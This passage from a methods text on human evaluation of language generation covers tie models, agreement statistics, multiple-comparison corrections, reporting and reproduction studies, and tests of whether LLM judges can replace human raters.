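where h measures A's advantage and v measures how readily raters call a tie. For h = 0.3 and v = 0.5, the three values are 1.35, 0.5 and 0.74. They add up to 2.59, so A wins with probability 0.52, B wins with probability 0.29, and 0.19 of comparisons are ties. Leaving out the ties, A wins 65% of the time. Ties become rarer as the systems move apart. With v still at 0.5, they make up 20% of comparisons between equal systems and 14% when h is 1.

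Petrova and colleagues used this model with a separate v for each criterion. For two equally good systems, a tie rate of 10% corresponds to a v of about 0.2, and a rate of 65% to a v of about 3.7. The model also estimates how certain a system's rank is. Under it, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 systems.

Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, use a simpler method for two systems. They estimate the rates of wins, ties and losses together, then calculate the probability that the win rate is higher than the loss rate. They declare a winner if this probability exceeds 97.5%. For 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses, it is about 87%, so there is no winner yet. More ties would not change this probability, but they would show that the choice between the systems rarely matters.

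Their procedure collects judgements in batches and stops comparing a pair of systems once one has won. Combined with automatic scores whose error rates the team estimated from the human judgements, it needed about half the usual number of human ratings and gave the same outcome as a fully human evaluation in 95% of cases. However, every check for a winner is another chance to declare a false one. If a designer applies an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches, two equally good systems will appear different in about 14% of studies. The designer can avoid this by fixing the number of items in advance or using a stricter threshold at each check.

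### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but raters who guess also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Multiplying the two raters' shares for each answer and adding up the results gives the chance agreement. If both raters pick A 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. *Krippendorff's alpha* makes a similar correction based on disagreements. It works with any number of raters, even when some answers are missing, and on a rating scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

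In two invented studies, two raters each compare systems A and B on 100 items. When they disagree, each rater picks A half the time.

| | Both pick A | Both pick B | Disagree | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched systems | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A clearly better | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The raters agree equally often in both studies, but kappa and alpha are much lower when one system wins most of the time. A low value may therefore reflect a one-sided contest rather than poor rating. Alpha can also be decent when percent agreement is modest. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, pairs of human raters gave identical scores only 46 to 53% of the time, but 78 to 82% of their scores were within one point, and alpha was 0.67 to 0.72. A report should give both percent agreement and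 a chance-corrected figure, along with how often raters chose each answer.

#### Low agreement with a firm ranking

Raters can show low agreement on single items and still produce a reliable ranking of systems, because the ranking averages over many items. Suppose every rater has a 60% chance of preferring A on every item, independently of the other raters. Two raters then agree on 52% of items, exactly the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Yet over 1,000 items A's win rate will be close to 60%, with a 95% interval of about three points on either side.

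Real studies show a milder version of this. When Riley and colleagues compared two translators' rankings of the English-to-Chinese systems on one document at a time, the average Kendall correlation was 0.29. When each ranking covered all the documents that both translators had judged, it was 0.85. For English to German, the figures were 0.40 and 0.69. Translators agreed less for English to Chinese than for English to German on single documents, but more when the rankings covered all shared documents, so neither figure can substitute for the other.

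Low agreement caused by carelessness still increases the number of items needed. Suppose attentive raters would prefer A 65% of the time, but 30% of judgements are guesses. A's expected win rate falls to 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 50 = 60.5%, and the number of items needed for 80% power rises from 85 to 176. More items can make up for random guesses, but not for a mistake that most raters share, such as trusting an assertive tone.

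### Several criteria, several chances of a false finding

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between equal systems. A study that tests four criteria and overall preference has five such chances. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With three systems, there are three pairs to compare on each question, which makes 15 tests and raises the probability to 54%. Ratings on different criteria usually correlate, so the real figures are somewhat lower but still far above 5%.

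*Holm's method* keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less. The designer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, the smallest must be at most 0.05/4, the next at most 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05. The first result to miss its threshold counts as unsettled, and so do all the results after it. The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among those declared. Its thresholds for the same sorted p-values are 0.05 × 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4, and every result up to the last one that meets its threshold counts as a finding.

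| Criterion | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.010 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Coverage | 0.020 | 0.0167 | No | 0.0250 | Yes |
| Relevance | 0.030 | 0.0250 | No | 0.0375 | Yes |
| Factual accuracy | 0.200 | 0.0500 | No | 0.0500 | No |

Holm's method suits a decision about which system to release, where one false finding could have serious consequences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method suits an exploratory study whose findings someone will test again. Either correction must cover every comparison the researchers made, including any they did not report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, enforces this by running every pairwise comparison and correcting all the results together.

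In the best-of-three study, even A's lead over C becomes uncertain. A sign test on 45 picks against 25 gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is above Holm's threshold of 0.0167 for the smallest p-value among three pairs.

Corrections also increase the sample size needed. If a difference has to pass the strictest of four thresholds, detecting a 60% win rate with 80% power takes about 276 items instead of 194. A designer can avoid most of that increase by naming one main comparison before collecting any data, such as overall preference between the new system and the current one. The designer tests that comparison at the full 5% level to decide the winner, and reports the criteria separately, with their own correction, to help explain the result.

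## Reporting the study, repeating it and checking model judges against it

To check a claim that one system won, a reader needs the counts behind it, who judged which items, how the researchers counted ties and how many comparisons they tested. Repeating the study also requires the source texts, the outputs, the instructions and a screenshot of what the judges saw. Most published papers give only part of this information.

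### What papers leave out

Mei and colleagues listed 20 points that a report on a human evaluation could cover, then checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for any information on each point. The table shows most of the points.

| Information | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Criteria | 98% |
| Number of samples judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about the raters' background | 71% |
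| Guidelines for raters | about 50% |
| Reasons for choosing the criteria | about 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | about 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Statistics such as confidence intervals | 9% |
| Power calculation | 0% |

The median paper covered 7 of the 20 points, and only five papers covered more than 13. Not every point applies to every study, but Mei and colleagues expect most studies to cover 15 or 16. Since no paper reported a power calculation, the usual three raters and 170 samples seem to be chosen out of habit. If the 170 samples were separate pairwise comparisons without ties, they would be enough to detect a win rate of about 61%, but not one closer to 50%.

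Actual practice is probably worse than the table suggests, because the coders gave credit for any information at all, even counting a single line of instructions as guidelines. The percentages also contain some coding error. On five test papers, three of the coders agreed with the lead authors on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of only 0.51. Elsewhere in the paper, a passage that Mei and colleagues offer as a model of good reporting gives these figures as 73% and 0.54. Such mismatches are easier to avoid if the analysis script writes its figures straight into the report.

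### Trying to repeat published studies

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe an attempt by a network of laboratories to repeat human evaluations and learn what makes their results hold. The team searched the ACL conference and the journal TACL for papers from 2018 to 2022 that contained the words "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. The number then shrank quickly:

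1. The team removed 61 papers. Most of them reported no new human evaluation, and a few would have cost over $2,000 to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors. That left 116.
2. Fewer than 5% of the 116 gave enough public information for someone to repeat the study, so the team wrote to the authors of all of them. Authors of 45 papers replied.
3. Authors of 20 papers sent enough information to continue. Many of the others no longer had the files, often because the student who ran the study had left.
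4. For 15 papers, or 13% of the 116, the team could establish all the properties it needed to record.
5. The team chose six experiments from these papers and found flaws in all but one.

*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, a companion paper by Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), lists the flaws, which included reporting mistakes, script errors and improvised interventions during experiments. The team also examined 20 randomly chosen papers and found that one, again 5%, was repeatable from public information. With so small a sample, that result is compatible with a true share anywhere from near zero to about 25%. The missing details are more informative. Of the 26 experiments in those papers, 14 had a clear number of participants, and only 5 made clear whether raters saw definitions of the criteria.

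#### How far the results held

The companion paper also collects repeats that other researchers carried out for shared tasks between 2020 and 2022. Five of them allow system rankings to be compared with the original study's, on 13 measures in total. The rankings were the same on three measures and completely reversed on three. On the other seven, the rank correlation with the original ranged from 0.2 to 0.73. No repeat reproduced all the rankings of its original study. The complete reversals probably involve only two systems, and two close systems can easily swap places by chance.

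Scores were also less stable on some tasks than on others. Belz and colleagues measured how much the original and repeated scores varied relative to their average, with 0 meaning no difference. The variation was 6 when raters chose between two labels, 14 to 18 for two measures of fluency, and 34 for information coverage. These figures come from different studies, so the criterion may not be the only cause of the gaps between them, but they fit the finding that people judge coverage inconsistently without a list of points to check.

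After finding so many flaws, the network changed its plan. It would standardize each study and correct its errors, have two laboratories run the corrected version, and compare the two new results. *ReproHum #0927-03*, by Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, reports a repeat of a fluency evaluation from this second phase of the project, which did not reproduce the original result. The new participants were more inclined to prefer one system's responses. Because the team had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants or their individual answers, it is hard to tell whether the first result was a fluke or the two groups of raters had different standards. Publishing every rater's answers, with names removed, lets a later team investigate such differences.

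### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, offer an online form for recording the details of a human evaluation. It has five sections:

1. The paper and any supporting files.
2. The systems, including their inputs, outputs and languages.
3. The sample of outputs, the raters and the design of the experiment.
4. The criteria and how raters judged them, with a separate copy of this section for each criterion.
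5. Ethics.

Version 3.0 splits several broad questions into more precise ones. One question about the type of raters became four: whether they were subject experts, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew them and whether the researchers were raters themselves. Three questions now cover the method, result and code for the power calculation. Version 3.0 also separates agreement between raters from a rater's agreement with their own earlier answers.

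The fourth section helps with the confusion over names. It records the criterion name and definition that raters saw, and the matching standard name from the QCET taxonomy. If researchers call a criterion "fluency" but ask raters only about grammar, filling in this section should expose the mismatch.

The best time to complete the form is after the design is final but before data collection starts. The researchers can then submit it as a *preregistration*, a dated public record of their plan, and later note anything that had to change. The first datasheet, from 2021, was already suitable for this, and *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of its questions for researchers to answer in advance. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) also recommends preregistration, along with better coding practices, more piloting and testing, and correcting errors after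 publication.

A completed form doesn't guarantee a sound study. Mei and colleagues point out that researchers fill in such checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check the answers. The form is also long, though Belz and Thomson report that it takes much less time to complete after the first use.

### A model reporting paragraph

The main text needs only the essentials, which fit into one long paragraph. This one describes an invented best-of-three study:

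> The study tested whether complaint handlers at a water company prefer summaries by a new system, A, to summaries by the current system, B. It also included a cheaper system, C. The team removed duplicates and any complaints used to develop the systems, then drew 260 at random from those of September 2026. Each system wrote one summary per complaint, with a limit of 80 words. Twenty-six handlers, none of whom had worked on the systems, judged ten complaints each in paid working time. They saw the complaint beside three unlabelled summaries in random order and answered the question "Which summary would you rather work from?", with "no clear best" as an option. They picked A 108 times, B 72 times and C 60 times, and found no clear best 20 times. The team had registered A against B as the main comparison. A received 60% of the 180 picks that went to either system (95% interval 52% to 68%, from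 resampling handlers). The team had planned to collect 194 such picks, enough to detect a 60% win rate with 80% power, but "no clear best" was more common than expected. Solely to measure agreement, each handler also judged two complaints from a colleague's set, and the answers matched on 31 of these 52 complaints (60%, kappa 0.42). A 27th handler failed both attention checks, so the team discarded that person's answers under a rule set in advance and reassigned the ten complaints. If the discarded answers are used instead of their replacements, A's share is 59%. Nobody checked the summaries for factual errors, so the study does not show which system is most accurate. The appendix contains the datasheet, instructions, prompts, model versions, a screenshot and all individual answers.

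Readers can use these counts to do their own calculations. Someone who objects to leaving out C and the undecided answers can work out that A was the first choice for 42% of all complaints. Readers can also check whether C split the vote. Without C as an option, B would have caught up with A only if at least 48 of C's 60 picks had gone to B. That is unlikely unless B's and C's summaries are very similar, which readers can check if the outputs are public.

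### How researchers use model judges

Researchers increasingly use human evaluations to check a *model judge*, a language model used as a rater. Yang and colleagues found model judges in fewer than 1% of text-generation papers before 2023. By 2025, more papers used model judges than human evaluation, whose share had fallen from 51% in 2020 to 43%. After adjusting for year, task and conference, however, papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, so model judges have not simply replaced people.

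Of the 679 papers with a model judge, 433 also had human raters, but only 254 of those reported how well the two matched. About three quarters of the other 179 could have made the comparison, because they had used people and a model on at least one of the same criteria. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in how well papers reported human ratings when those ratings were used to check a judge.

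For 70 papers, Yang and colleagues extracted the results for each criterion by hand. The median correlation between judges and people was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, with large differences between studies. The judges may not be entirely to blame. If human scores are noisy, even a perfect judge can't match them perfectly. The highest correlation to expect is

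√(reliability of the human scores)

so with a reliability of 0.5, a perfect judge would reach only about 0.71. Correlations also fall when nearly all the outputs are fluent, because most of the remaining differences between their scores are noise.

The 70 papers date from 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved greatly since then, so a current judge may do better. But its performance can still depend on the criterion. In 2026, Hwang and colleagues tested a model judge on research reports, and its judgments matched those of near-experts better on coverage than on relevance.

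Weak results on fluency matter less for summaries than they once did. Yang and colleagues found that human evaluations of summaries now assess fluency and informativeness less often, and factual accuracy and omissions more often. Fluency has also become a less common criterion for dialogue systems, which they suggest is because newer models are good at it. These trends are approximate because the counts are based on each criterion's name rather than on what raters judged.

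### Testing whether a judge can replace raters

A correlation has no natural cutoff for deciding whether a model judge is good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test of whether the model agrees with a group of raters about as well as a member of that group does.

1. Have at least three people judge the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and have the model judge them too.
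2. Leave out one rater. On each item, calculate how closely the model agrees with the remaining raters. For choices, this is the share of them who gave the same answer. For scores, it is based on the distance between the scores.
3. Calculate how closely the omitted rater agrees with the same people.
4. Count the items on which the model did at least as well as the omitted rater, and those on which the rater did at least as well as the model. Items on which they did equally well count for both.
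5. Test whether the model's share is higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is.
6. Repeat this for every rater and correct the p-values for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half the raters.

The statistic in step 5 is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is the rater's share minus the model's share, s is the standard deviation of that difference across items, and n is the number of items. A strongly negative t favours the model. With fewer than 30 items, Calderon and colleagues recommend a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution.

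Suppose three raters and a model each pick the best summary for 100 articles, and ε is 0.1.

| Rater left out | Model closer to the others | Equally close | Rater closer | Model's share | Rater's share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 60 | 15 | 85% | 75% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 15 | 68 | 17 | 83% | 85% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 22 | 64 | 14 | 86% | 78% | 0.002 |

The recommended correction is the Benjamini-Yekutieli method, which is stricter than Benjamini-Hochberg and suits tests that depend on one another. After this correction, the model still wins against raters 1 and 3, so it passes. To compare several judges, Calderon and colleagues average each model's shares. The average here is 85%, which is the estimated chance that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater.

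In this test, a model can win against a rater even if it does slightly worse, because the allowance ε offsets a small deficit. For example, rater 2 was closer to the others slightly more often than the model was, but with 400 items and the same percentages, the model would still win against rater 2. The designer should therefore choose ε before seeing the results and report it.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on nine of them. Trying many combinations makes it more likely that one passes by luck, and the correction in step 6 doesn't account for this because it covers only the raters. A designer who experiments with prompts should choose the best one on some items and run the test on others.

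### When the raters are wrong

Calderon and colleagues assume that no verified answers are available, so the test uses the raters' collective view as the standard. This is reasonable for overall preference, since the purpose is to predict what people like. It is less reasonable for factual accuracy, because all the raters can be wrong.

Suppose 30 of 100 summaries contain an error, and three raters all mark the same 15 and miss the rest. One judge marks exactly the same summaries as the raters. A better judge marks 27 of the 30, including those 15, and doesn't mark any summary that is free of errors.

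| | Faulty summaries found, of 30 | Agreement with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the raters' blind spots | 15 | 100% |
| Better judge | 27 | 88% |

With ε at 0.1, the first judge passes the test and the better one fails against every rater, because it disagrees with them on 12 items. This is plausible, since the freelancers in *STORYSUMM* missed many errors despite agreeing closely. *Averaging Bias* suggests that common faithfulness datasets may also contain errors that raters accepted. A judge that rates assertive text as more accurate, as people do, would look better in such a comparison than one that checks the facts.

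For factual accuracy, the designer should measure the judge's recall and precision on verified labels, such as planted errors or marks that someone has checked. When the judge and the raters disagree, the designer should recheck the source text, because either side may be right. For coverage, the judge and the raters should work from the same list of required points, so that any disagreement is about whether the output includes a point, not whether the point matters.

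Yang and colleagues recommend checking a judge separately on every criterion and relying mainly on human experts where the match is poor. The judge should also be checked separately for each system. Suppose people prefer systems A and B equally often in 100 comparisons, and a judge agrees with them on 90. If the 10 disagreements are split evenly between A and B, the judge's results also show a tie. If all 10 favour A, its win rate rises to 60%, even though people like the two systems equally.
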